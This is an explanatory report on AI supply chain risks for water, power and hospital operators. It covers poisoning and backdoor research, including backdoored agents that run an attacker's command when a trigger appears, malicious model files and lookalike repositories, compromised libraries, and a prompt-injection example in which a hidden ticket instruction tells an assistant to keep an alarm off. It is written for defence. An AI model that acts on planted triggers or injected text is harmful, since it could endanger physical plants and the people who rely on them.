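# Security risks of the AI supply chain for critical infrastructure: third-party models, legacy systems and baseline security standards

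## What is the AI supply chain of a power grid, a water utility or a hospital?

Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure would seriously harm the public, such as energy, water, transport, health care and communications. The organisations that run these systems, known as operators, are adding artificial intelligence (AI) to them, for example to predict when a pump will fail or to help engineers search maintenance records. Other companies build, train and update much of this AI, and host it on their own computers. The AI supply chain is everything an AI system depends on, including data, models, software libraries, hardware, hosting and updates, along with the suppliers of each. A fault or an attack at any point in this chain can affect the service the public receives.

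Governments define critical infrastructure by law or policy. In the United States, a 2001 statute defines it as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have "a debilitating impact" on security, the economy or public health. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) counts 16 designated sectors and notes that private companies own much of the infrastructure in them. It also describes how hard it was to turn the definition into a list. By 2006, a federal database of critical assets had grown to 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks. Policy has since moved partly from protecting individual assets towards protecting functions, such as the supply of electricity. A list of assets such as dams and substations can easily leave out an AI supplier, though many operators may rely on its product.

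### Information technology and operational technology

An operator's computers are either information technology (IT), which handles information such as email, billing and customer records, or operational technology (OT), which monitors or controls physical processes. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes OT as programmable systems or devices "that interact with the physical environment". A hospital's OT includes the building automation system that runs its ventilation, fire alarms and door locks, and a railway's includes the system that stops a train before it enters a flooded section of track.

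CIMON's *WBUD Water Project (Case Study)* (2023), a manufacturer's account of its own products, describes how the Watts Bar Utility District, a water utility in Tennessee, automated 32 tank and pump stations. At stations like these, a sensor measures a quantity such as the water level in the tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that directly controls the pumps. The PLC compares the reading with a set point, the level engineers want, and switches a pump on or off with an electrical signal. At Watts Bar, the PLC can also run the pumps on a timetable, and it sends a warning to the SCADA system when something malfunctions.

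SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) software lets plant staff monitor and control many devices from one place. In the typical layout NIST describes, a central server polls the field devices at fixed intervals, perhaps every 5 or 60 seconds, displays the readings and sends back new set points. The PLC controls the equipment locally between polls, so a tank can keep filling while the SCADA screen is off. Designers often want a further fallback in case the PLC fails. *Chapter 9* of the Government of Ontario's design guidelines for sewage works calls for manual back-up on all automatic controls.

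Security specialists usually speak of three aims: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read the data), integrity (nobody has altered the data or the system without permission) and availability (the system works when people need it). In an office, confidentiality and integrity matter most, and a short outage is a nuisance. For OT, NIST puts safety first, then integrity and availability, then confidentiality.

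The reasons are physical. *Principles of operational technology cyber security*, which the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from several other countries, lists hazards such as high voltages, explosions, speeding trains and the chemicals in water treatment. Loss of service is also dangerous and can spread. In an example from NIST, a failed microwave link leaves a SCADA system unable to monitor a transmission grid, a large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance grows into a blackout that also stops water treatment works. Security measures can do harm too. Locking an account after three wrong passwords protects a payroll system, but in a control room it might keep plant staff from stopping a pump in an emergency. NIST treats any security measure that impairs safety as unacceptable.

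Confidentiality still matters. ASD's ACSC says that wiring diagrams and device addresses may stay valid for 20 years or more, and that an attacker who has them can build and test malicious software in advance. AI suppliers often want data from the same systems.

### Where AI sits in the Purdue model

Engineers commonly use the Purdue model to divide an operator's equipment and networks into levels, from field devices at level 0 to business networks at levels 4 and 5. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries use these levels to show where AI fits. The table follows their examples and adds a water utility's equipment.

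| Level | What sits there in a water utility | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Level sensors, flow meters, pumps, valves | Readings from these devices train predictive models or reveal large deviations |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units, which do a similar job at distant sites | Small pre-trained models on some modern controllers detect anomalies, balance loads or help to keep the process in a known safe state |
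| 2: local supervisory | SCADA and the screens that plant staff use | Models look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert plant staff |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | The historian, a database of past readings | Models predict which equipment will need maintenance and recommend actions to plant staff |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Office systems for planning, purchasing and analysis | Language models and AI agents support business processes; other models analyse OT and IT data together to detect threats |

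The consequences of an AI error depend on the level at which the model is used. A model on a level 1 controller may change what a pump does before anyone has checked its output. At levels 2 and 3, the examples mostly produce alerts and advice, which plant staff can review before anything changes on the equipment. At levels 4 and 5, the AI may work only on copies of data that have left the OT network, but a bad maintenance plan can still leave a worn pump in service.

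CISA and its partners observe that levels 0 to 3 typically use predictive models, while levels 4 and 5 typically use large language models. A predictive model learns from past data to produce a number or a category, such as the chance that a bearing will fail. A large language model takes in text and produces text. The split makes technical sense because sensor readings are numbers, and a small predictive model can run on a controller. Control work also needs prompt, repeatable answers, whereas language model developers usually build some randomness into the output. In the agencies' examples, AI agents, which take actions through software tools as well as answering questions, appear at the business levels.

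The agencies mix "established and potential" uses and give no counts, so their examples show where AI could fit but are weak evidence of how much of it operators have installed. The stack covers only the operator's own networks. A model in a supplier's cloud sits outside all of the levels but draws data from several of them. Some OT devices now come with AI built in, and CISA and its partners warn that these may need an internet connection to function.

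### The layers of the chain and who supplies them

*SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at Australia's national science agency, defines the AI supply chain as the "full dependency stack" needed to build, deploy and operate an AI system. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the stack into four parts, which are data, model, application and infrastructure. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, guidance that cyber agencies of eight countries issued in March 2026, has five parts because it counts third-party services separately. This is useful for an operator, which may buy only a service. *SoK* also includes update channels, which matter long after the purchase. Combined, these schemes give five layers.

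The first is data that a model learns from, such as sensor histories, text from the web and labelled images. Some of it comes from the operator, some from public sources or data brokers, and some from contractors who label examples by hand. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford University research centre GCSCC, warns that outsourced labelling can hide where training data came from and make later errors hard to trace.

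The second layer is the model, which developers create by training on data. A model is a file of numbers, called weights, together with the structure that uses them. Because training a large model from scratch is expensive, many developers start with a pre-trained model that a company or research group has published, often on a public repository such as Hugging Face. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset for their specific task. For an operator, any trained model that someone else built is a third-party model.

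The software around the model includes the frameworks that run it (such as PyTorch), dozens of smaller libraries, and the application that plant staff see. Companies and volunteers maintain the open-source parts, and public registries distribute them. The model and software run on hardware, usually with specialised processors that need their own drivers and firmware. The operator may keep this hardware on site or rent it from a cloud provider. The last layer is services and updates. Vendors, system integrators and support contractors install the system, maintain it and deliver new versions.

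### A pump-failure predictor

Suppose a water utility wants to know which of its pumps will break down. CISA and its partners describe a similar fictional case, in which an AI system is meant to detect generator failures 30 days ahead and reduce downtime by a quarter. The utility subscribes to a vendor's prediction service. Sensors on each pump record vibration, temperature and motor current, the utility's data historian stores the readings, and a small gateway computer sends them to the vendor's cloud service every few minutes. A model there estimates the probability that each pump will fail within a month, and the maintenance planner sees a ranked list. To make the model, the vendor downloaded one that another organisation had trained on readings from many kinds of machine, then fine-tuned it on its customers' pump records.

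The predictor never switches a pump. If it is wrong, the utility replaces a healthy pump too early or leaves a failing one in place. Even so, the utility now depends on all of the following:

- the developer that trained and published the original model;
- the people and companies that collected and labelled the data behind it;
- the public repository from which the vendor downloaded the file;
- the maintainers of the open-source libraries, and the registries that distribute them;
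- the other pump owners whose failure records went into the fine-tuning;
- the cloud provider that runs the service;
- the makers of the processors in the cloud provider's data centre, with their drivers and firmware;
- the vendor, which fine-tunes the model, writes the application and decides when either one changes;
- the makers of the sensors, PLCs and SCADA software that supply the readings;
- the system integrator that connected the plant to the cloud;
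- the telecommunications company that carries the data.

The utility would normally have contracts with the last four but not the first seven, and it may not know who the first seven are. Before a workshop, Plexal and GCSCC surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, and 78 per cent (about 14 people) reported limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The sample was small and drawn from fields as different as finance, logistics and defence, so the figure is not a rate for infrastructure operators, but it suggests that the pump buyer's position is common. The Coalition for Secure AI adds that having so many parties involved makes it hard to say who is responsible when something fails.

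A neighbouring utility's predictor may depend on several of the same suppliers, even if that utility chose another vendor. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk, meaning that one compromised model or library can affect otherwise unconnected organisations.

A power grid or a hospital would have a similar list with some different entries. Equipment makers already sell devices with built-in models that predict how a grid's frequency will change. Thapa and colleagues also describe a transmission company whose vendor supplies an AI assistant for sorting incidents and planning maintenance. The assistant searches engineering manuals, incident tickets and suppliers' notices, so whoever writes or stores those documents is also part of the supply chain. A hospital that let an outside AI service adjust its ventilation would depend on model developers, library maintainers and a cloud provider,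 much as the water utility does.

### How it differs from an ordinary software supply chain

Conventional software has long supply chains too. In 2020 attackers hid malicious code in an update from SolarWinds, whose products many governments and corporations used, and gained access to thousands of networks. An AI system is exposed to the same kind of attack, because much of it is conventional software.

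The model is a different kind of component. In a conventional alarm program, an engineer writes a rule such as "raise an alarm when vibration exceeds 7 millimetres per second", and a second engineer can find that line and check it. A trained model contains no such line. Its code sets out a general calculation, and the weights that came out of training determine the answer. A toy version of the pump predictor, with invented numbers, makes this concrete. Let v be a pump's vibration in millimetres per second and t its temperature in degrees above normal, and let the estimated probability of failure be

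p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·v + b·t + c))

Training sets the values of a, b and c. With a = 0.8, b = 0.1 and c = −6, a pump with v = 5 and t = 10 gets a probability of about 0.27. If a is 0.4 instead, the same pump gets about 0.05. A utility that sends a crew when the probability exceeds 0.2 would no longer send one to this pump, even though the program's code is the same. Different training data could cause this change, and so could an attacker who edits the file before it reaches the operator.

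A reviewer could still work out what a model with three numbers had done. The Coalition for Secure AI describes neural networks with hundreds of millions of nodes, where what the system has learned is spread across all the weights and no single weight has a readable meaning. A pump predictor may be far smaller, and simple statistical models remain readable, so the difficulty depends on the model's size and complexity. Engineers have to check larger models mainly by feeding in known cases and comparing the answers with what they expect. Researchers are developing tools that explain a model's individual decisions, but CISA and its partners consider it an open question whether these would be adequate for OT.

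A second difference is that the vendor decides when a hosted model changes. When a utility updates software in its own OT, NIST expects both the vendor and the utility to test the new version first, and staff may have to schedule the outage weeks ahead. By contrast, the vendor of the cloud predictor can retrain the model overnight or replace the downloaded model with a newer release, and the maintenance planner will see the same screen the next morning. Plexal and GCSCC write that customers of such services may have little or no view of how suppliers maintain and update their models. Other cloud software can also change this way, but with a model the vendor itself may be unable to list what changed, because retraining can shift all the weights together and nobody wrote down the new behaviour.

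A model's accuracy can also fall when the vendor has changed nothing. CISA and its partners call this drift. For example, the utility might install a new type of pump or change its pumping schedule, so that the readings no longer resemble the training data and the predictions get worse.

### Legacy systems and baseline standards

A frequently updated cloud model may receive its readings from a controller that nobody has altered in 15 years. A legacy system is equipment or software still in use although it is outdated, hard to change or no longer supported by its maker. OT has many legacy systems because its equipment lasts a long time. NIST puts the usual lifetime of IT components at three to five years and that of OT components at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Many OT systems run operating systems whose makers no longer issue fixes. Older devices may lack encryption, error logging or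 even password protection, and have no spare computing power to add them. Whether a system is legacy depends on more than its age. A 20-year-old controller may be serviceable if its maker still supports it, while the gateway for the pump predictor would become a legacy system within a few years if its vendor went out of business.

A baseline security standard sets out the minimum security measures that a government, regulator or standards body expects or requires every organisation in scope to take. An operator with more at stake may need to do much more. ASD's ACSC says in its OT principles that all critical infrastructure organisations should, among other baselines, identify the systems vital to their services and understand where those systems connect to anything outside the OT network. A utility that met the second baseline would at least know that its pump data goes to a vendor's cloud.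 The European Telecommunications Standards Institute has published baseline cyber security requirements for AI models and systems. CISA and its partners count that document among the leading AI standards, but caution that the international AI standards written so far broadly suit IT environments and that OT lacks AI standards of its own.

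## How can a model be compromised before it reaches the operator?

An attacker can tamper with the water utility's pump predictor without entering the utility's network. False records in the training data could change what the model learns, and someone with access to the finished model could alter its weights or hide a program in its file. An attacker could also break into a software library that the vendor uses, or publish a fake model under a familiar name for the vendor to download. The vendor would then install the altered component and deliver it to customers as part of its normal service.

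Some of these attacks change the model's answers. Others use the model or its libraries to install ordinary malware on a computer, and the model may still answer correctly. Security teams have long experience of looking for malware, but an occasional wrong answer is harder to recognise as an attack because every model makes some mistakes.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training or reference data to change how a model behaves. One simple form is label flipping. If someone with access to the vendor's pump records marked failed pumps as healthy, a model trained on those records would underestimate the risk for every pump. The utility would notice breakdowns the ranked list had not predicted, and the vendor could look for the fault by testing the model on trusted records.

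A backdoor is harder to notice because it is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, and the model otherwise performs normally. According to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, a trigger in text can be a particular word, a sentence or even a writing style, and a trigger in an image can be a pattern too faint for people to see. For the pump predictor, the trigger might be an unusual combination of readings. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025) describes a language model that researchers poisoned so that it misclassified security alerts. Staff who relied on such a model could miss an intrusion.

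### The 250-document study

Earlier experiments on poisoning a language model's main training data usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of that data, such as 0.1 per cent. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (weights). Each model normally received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a ratio that uses computing power efficiently. The team also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination three times.

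Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger string, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. An attack counted as successful if it increased perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

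The 250 poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. They made up 0.00016 per cent of the about 260 billion tokens used to train the 13-billion-parameter model, and 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training data. The poisoning worked in both models, although the larger one was trained on more than 20 times as much clean data.

If an attack needed a fixed share r of a dataset with D tokens, the attacker would have to plant r × D / 1,680 documents. The table shows that number for a share of 0.1 per cent, alongside the share that 250 documents represent. The last row is a hypothetical model far larger than any the team trained.

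| Training data | Documents needed for a fixed 0.1 per cent | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens (600 million parameters) | about 7,100 | 0.0035 per cent |
| 260 billion tokens (13 billion parameters) | about 155,000 | 0.00016 per cent |
| 15 trillion tokens (hypothetical) | about 8.9 million | 0.000003 per cent |

One person could write the 250 documents this attack needs. If it instead required a fixed percentage of the training data, larger datasets would protect larger models, because few attackers could place millions of documents on the web unnoticed. Filtering is also harder when the required number is fixed. If an attacker plants 2,500 documents and a filter removes 90 per cent, the necessary 250 remain. Larger datasets also draw on more websites, which gives the attacker more places to post. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker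 could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, equal to about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training dataset.

The team found the same pattern in fine-tuning. It gave two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack, whose success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. A vendor therefore cannot assume that many accurate customer records will offset a few false ones. However, these experiments used language models and do not show how a small numerical predictor would respond.

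The main result has clear limits. Gibberish is easy to notice and does little harm, and Anthropic's own summary describes the backdoors as simple and the behaviour they trigger as low-stakes. The team did not give its poisoned models the further training that developers use to make a finished assistant, and its largest model was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result makes poisoning a more plausible threat but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

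### From gibberish to harmful actions

In October 2026, Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, one meant to make an AI agent run an attacker's program whenever the trigger appeared. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which up to 0.1 per cent was poison. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues commands on a computer. They gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if at least one attempt included the malicious command.

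One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, which could appear in a user's ordinary request. When 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the attack succeeded on 13.1 per cent of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9 per cent for the middle one and 92.7 per cent for the largest. Another trigger, a rare string of symbols, succeeded on only 10.5 per cent of prompts for the largest model. Without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the malicious command in at most 0.06 per cent of samples.

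An everyday trigger is worrying for infrastructure because operators' files are full of distinctive names for sites, substations and devices. If an attacker chose one of these names as the trigger, the operator's staff would activate the backdoor during routine work, and the attacker would not need access to the network.

This attack took far more than 250 documents. In this study, a poisoning rate of 0.1 per cent meant about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4 per cent of prompts, a result from a single training run. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many documents backdoors need in general. Hu and colleagues kept the size of the training data constant, so they did not test whether a fixed number of documents would still produce this behaviour as datasets grow. They found that larger models were more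 vulnerable at the same poisoning rate.

### Backdoored weights and fine-tuning add-ons

An attacker can also tamper with a model directly, since anyone can download a published model, fine-tune it to add a backdoor and upload the result as an improved version. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which tens of poisoned examples made a model produce targeted malicious outputs while it stayed accurate on normal inputs.

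The same risk applies to fine-tuning add-ons, which are small files of adjustments that a developer applies to a larger base model. The best-known type is LoRA. The pump predictor's vendor might choose its base model carefully but then take an add-on from an unknown account, perhaps because it is advertised as improving results on vibration data.

The utility would see a model that passed its acceptance tests. It can compare the file's fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one the developer published. If someone edited the file after publication, the codes will differ. This check cannot detect a backdoor that the developer put there or unknowingly inherited from poisoned data.

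### Can further training remove a backdoor, or testing find it?

A vendor that distrusts a downloaded model could try to remove any backdoor by training the model further on clean data. Souly and colleagues gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switched its output from English to German, then continued its general training on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The attack's success rate fell slowly from near 100 per cent, at a speed that varied with how they had mixed in the poisoned data. They suggest that clean training may eventually remove backdoors in some settings.

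Hu and colleagues got the opposite result with the agents they built, each of which went through three stages of clean training after the poisoned one. In the largest model, the everyday trigger's success rate was 92.0, 91.3 and 92.7 per cent after the first, second and third clean stages. The rate had been low before the clean training because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. The backdoor began to work once clean training taught the model that format.

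The two results are compatible because the clean training differed. Souly and colleagues gave their model more of the general text it had already been learning from, whereas the agents learned new skills. Fine-tuning a downloaded model on pump records is closer to teaching it new skills, so a vendor should not expect this to remove the backdoor. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* reaches the same practical conclusion about continued clean training. However, the strongest evidence that backdoors persist comes from models of up to 4 billion parameters, and Souly and colleagues describe previous findings as inconclusive.

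Ordinary testing is poor at detecting backdoors. On a set of general ability tests, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models scored 58.5 per cent and the clean one 58.3 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that such tests do not reveal the backdoor. More tests of the same sort would not help, because the hidden behaviour appears only when a prompt contains the trigger, and the tester does not know what the trigger is.

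More specialised methods examine a model's internal workings for signs of poisoning, pick out suspicious inputs, or try to restore normal behaviour. The survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* notes that such methods need access to the model's internals and a small set of clean data. A vendor with the model file could try them, but a utility that only sends readings to a hosted service lacks the necessary access.

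Tests that use the operator's own material are more likely to reveal a backdoor with an everyday trigger. The file-path backdoor worked almost equally well on paths that had never appeared in the poisoned documents, so a tester would need only to include a path of the right kind. The tester would also have to repeat each request, since the 92.7 per cent figure allows 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run, whatever the trigger.

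### Model files that run code

Many developers save models in pickle, a format for storing objects in the Python programming language. Loading a pickle file can run instructions inside it, so a malicious file can start a program before the model makes any predictions. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, examined one such file, a fine-tuning add-on on the model repository Hugging Face. When Ali loaded it in a controlled environment, it ran commands, gathered information about the computer, opened sensitive files and connected to outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the add-on as unsafe, but anyone could still download it.

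At a utility or its vendor, the most visible sign of a compromised model might be an unexplained connection from the computer running it to an unknown server. Developers can avoid the weakness of pickle by using safetensors, a format that stores the weights without executable code, but other files in a model's repository can still be harmful. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog found in November 2026. The settings file of a fake Llama model directed the loading software to a program that stole credentials. The program ran if the user had allowed the repository to supply its own code. An AI agent had built the fake model and tested it on its own machine, which exposed the agent's keys. JFrog found no evidence of real victims.

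Operators that want to keep their data on site may run language models on their own computers, often from files in the GGUF format. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports two attacks on users of these files. Both abused the chat template, a short program that arranges each conversation before the model reads it. In three models, the template could insert a hidden instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. In two others, the attacker had placed a Windows remote-control program in a part of the file that loading software ignores. Days after uploading these models, the attacker changed their templates so that every answer began with a command that, if the user copied and ran it, would start the hidden program.

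The attacker in these cases did not need to change the weights, so tests of the weights would have found nothing. The attacker added the instruction to the two models with the hidden program some time after uploading them, so a check of the template on the day of the upload would have missed it too.

### What scanners miss, and how many bad files there are

Hugging Face scans uploaded files, but the scans can miss malicious ones. One of its tools, Picklescan, compares the functions in a pickle file with a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs, a security company, says such a list cannot keep up with new attack methods, and notes that researchers at another company had already found dangerous functions missing from it. ReversingLabs also found malicious pickle files that were partly broken, which Picklescan could not scan properly. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging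 Face* describes a file in an older format that the loading software accepted but the scanners could not read. Every scan result for the repository was either "No issue" or "Queued".

A scanner that looked only at the last few kilobytes of the malicious GGUF files would have missed the hidden programs, and Düzgün reports that antivirus software did not detect the compressed one. In JFrog's November case, the attacker returned five hours later with a second model that contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning.

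Counts of malicious files vary widely. On 26 November 2026 Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, all GGUF, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious. The scan did not count harmful pickle files or poisoned weights. JFrog's case alone led Hugging Face to disable 13 repositories on 24 November.

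The Next Web (2026) reports a much larger figure from Protect AI, a company that scans models in partnership with Hugging Face. Protect AI had examined more than four million models and identified about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, or roughly 1.3 per cent of models if both counts use the same unit. Düzgün counted models in which an attacker had planted something harmful, whereas a suspicious issue may be a risky function that a careless developer used for an innocent purpose. An operator can infer that files needing a closer look are fairly common and that confirmed attacks of the types these researchers know how to find are rare.

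Removing a file from one repository leaves other copies in circulation. Hugging Face had disabled all five GGUF models by 29 November. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on the same day an exact copy of one was on Ollama, another model download service, where it had 173 downloads. Users who had already downloaded the models still had the files.

### Lookalike names

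The simplest attack is to publish a fake model under a name similar to that of a genuine one. OpenAI had released a model called Privacy Filter, and in May 2026 an account named Open-OSS published a repository called "privacy-filter" with an almost identical description. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository included a program that fetched software for stealing information from Windows computers. Hugging Face listed it among its most popular repositories, and it had more than 200,000 downloads before the company removed it.

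That number counts downloads rather than people, and the malware affected only those who ran the program. A vendor's engineer might still have taken the familiar name, convincing description and high download count as signs of quality. The account name was the best clue that the page was fake, because OpenAI publishes under its own name. Checking the file's fingerprint offers no protection if the engineer takes the fingerprint from the fake page.

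Checking the account name would not be enough if an attacker took over the genuine account or the repository service. In July 2026, Hugging Face confirmed a cyberattack powered by an AI agent (Fadilpašić, 2026, *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*).

### Compromised libraries and agent tools

Two attacks on LiteLLM in 2026 show how a fault in one library can reach many organisations. This open-source library lets an application use more than 100 language models through a single interface. A vendor might build it into an assistant that searches maintenance manuals. Developers had downloaded it more than 480 million times, according to JFrog's *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*.

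The March attack began with Trivy, an open-source tool that scans software for security weaknesses. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) dates Trivy's compromise to 19 March. JFrog found that LiteLLM's automated build system always installed the newest version of Trivy without checking its integrity. The malicious version copied credentials from the build system, and the attackers used them to publish two altered releases of LiteLLM on 24 March. According to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the public registry for Python libraries, the malware ran on installation, collected credentials and files, and sent them to a remote server.

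Users downloaded the altered releases more than 119,000 times. PyPI received the first of 13 reports 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and quarantined the library 2 hours and 32 minutes after the upload. LiteLLM puts the exposure at only about 40 minutes, but PyPI's figure fits the downloads better. At the library's usual rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would produce about 68,000 installations, well below the recorded downloads. Over 2 hours and 32 minutes, the total would be about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46 per cent. PyPI estimates from this that 40 to 50 per cent of installations automatically took the newest version.

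An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), reports that the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 automated software pipelines. Many users could have avoided it by waiting to install new releases, because the altered versions were available for less than three hours. PyPI suggests setting installation tools to ignore recent releases, such as those less than three days old. It warns that urgent security fixes need an exception, or the delay will leave known weaknesses open.

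By 30 March the company had built a clean version with a new release system that separated tasks and added stronger checks, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). On 21 October attackers compromised its release process again. *Contained*, the company's incident report (Dholakia, Jaffer and colleagues, 2026), says that version 1.107.0 contained compiled malware that stole credentials and loaded tools for running commands remotely. The attackers published this version on PyPI and in a registry of ready-to-run software images. By that evening the company had withdrawn the affected releases and believed it had identified the chain of attack. Earlier versions were safe, and the attack did not affect customers who used the private enterprise edition. A vendor that had reviewed LiteLLM's improvements after March and found them convincing would still have been exposed if it had installed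 the new public release that day.

In May 2026 attackers also compromised a release of the Python library that the French developer Mistral AI provides for using its models. LiteLLM's *Security Update* on the Mistral compromise told anyone who had installed and used the release to treat every password and key on the machine as stolen. An AI agent's tools, such as a program that searches a database or opens a work order, often come from the same registries. A compromised tool may be able to use any access the operator has given it, such as permission to read maintenance files or change a repair schedule.

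### What AI developers report

Besides known attacks, developers deal with everyday faults that weaken security. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, December 2025), which shares its main title with the Plexal and GCSCC report, draws on more than two million discussions from Hugging Face and the software platform GitHub. The researchers used keyword searches and a trained classifier to identify 312,868 discussions that appeared to concern security. They then read a sample of 753 and sorted the problems and solutions into four themes. One discussion could contain several problems.

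| Theme | Typical problems | Problems recorded | Solutions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and software | Incompatible components, unsafe file loading, insecure settings | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | Outdated or malicious libraries, weak access controls | 339 | 289 |
| Model | Harmful or endless output, manipulated inputs | 164 | 33 |
| Data | Leaked information, contaminated training data | 77 | 6 |

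About 62 per cent of the recorded problems concerned systems and software. The largest group, with 325 problems, was incompatibility between components, which can crash a system without an attacker. Unsafe file loading accounted for 85. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions referred to an entry in the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so an operator relying on the catalogue alone would miss most of what developers were discussing.

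The low count for data does not show that poisoning is rare, because developers can report only what they notice and a well-made backdoor produces no visible symptoms. The study also covers only open-source projects, so it misses problems in private vendors' systems. The clearest warning sign in the results is the shortage of fixes for models and data. The researchers recorded 20 solutions for every 100 problems with models and 8 for every 100 with data, compared with 85 for external tools. Developers often changed a faulty model's inputs or filtered its outputs instead of fixing the fault.

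## What new risks appear once an AI component is connected?

Connecting the water utility's pump predictor creates new risks even if its training data is accurate, its weights are unaltered and its libraries are sound. To be useful, the predictor needs a gateway with a route to the vendor's cloud, a steady supply of readings, and a maintenance planner who trusts its ranked list enough to act on it. An attacker can exploit the route and the planner's trust. Even without an attacker, the vendor can change the model, the plant can change, or the service can stop.

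### A new route into the plant

Before the purchase, the utility's historian may have had no link to any outside company. In the simplest arrangement, the new gateway only sends readings out, but the vendor may also want to log in to repair it, install new software and send results back to the utility's maintenance system. An attacker who breaks into the vendor's cloud or steals a support engineer's password could use that access to reach the gateway. From there, the attacker could try to break into the historian, the SCADA server and the PLCs without attacking the model.

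What the attacker can do depends on what the gateway can reach. If the gateway can only send data, the attacker learns the sensor readings. If it shares a network with the PLCs, the attacker may be able to start and stop pumps, because some older PLCs have no password protection.

CISA and its partners warn that gathering operational data in one place can help an attacker plan a more precise attack on the physical process. For example, years of pump readings would show when each tank runs lowest and which stations have no spare pump, and the vendor holds such records for all its customers. Thapa and colleagues point out that network descriptions, procedures and passwords can also end up in a language model's training data, search index or logs, and that models sometimes output text they have memorised.

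### Instructions hidden in manuals and tickets

The pump predictor reads only numbers, so an attacker could feed it false readings but could not give it instructions. An assistant built on a large language model reads text, which exposes it to prompt injection, where the model wrongly treats text in a document or message as an instruction.

When an engineer asks an AI assistant a question, the software retrieves the most relevant passages from the utility's documents. It combines them with the question and the vendor's instructions, and the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens. Developers can mark where a document begins and train the model to ignore commands inside it. However, the model has no strict barrier between instructions and reference material, so it can sometimes follow a command in a manual as if the engineer had typed it.

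An attacker can give the assistant instructions without access to the model by putting them in something it will later read, such as a supplier's notice or an email to the help desk. For example, a contractor's ticket about pumping station 14 might include an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to report that the high-level alarm is faulty and should stay off. Staff who open the ticket would not see the instruction, but the search software would retrieve it whenever someone asks about station 14.

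False information can do the same damage as a hidden command. If someone changes the maximum pressure in a valve manual, the assistant will repeat the wrong figure while working just as its developers intended. A filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss the change because it contains none. The utility's protection depends on who can edit the manual and whether anyone checks the changes.

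### Agents with more access than they need

An assistant that only answers questions has to mislead a person before anything happens. An AI agent can act on the injected text itself.

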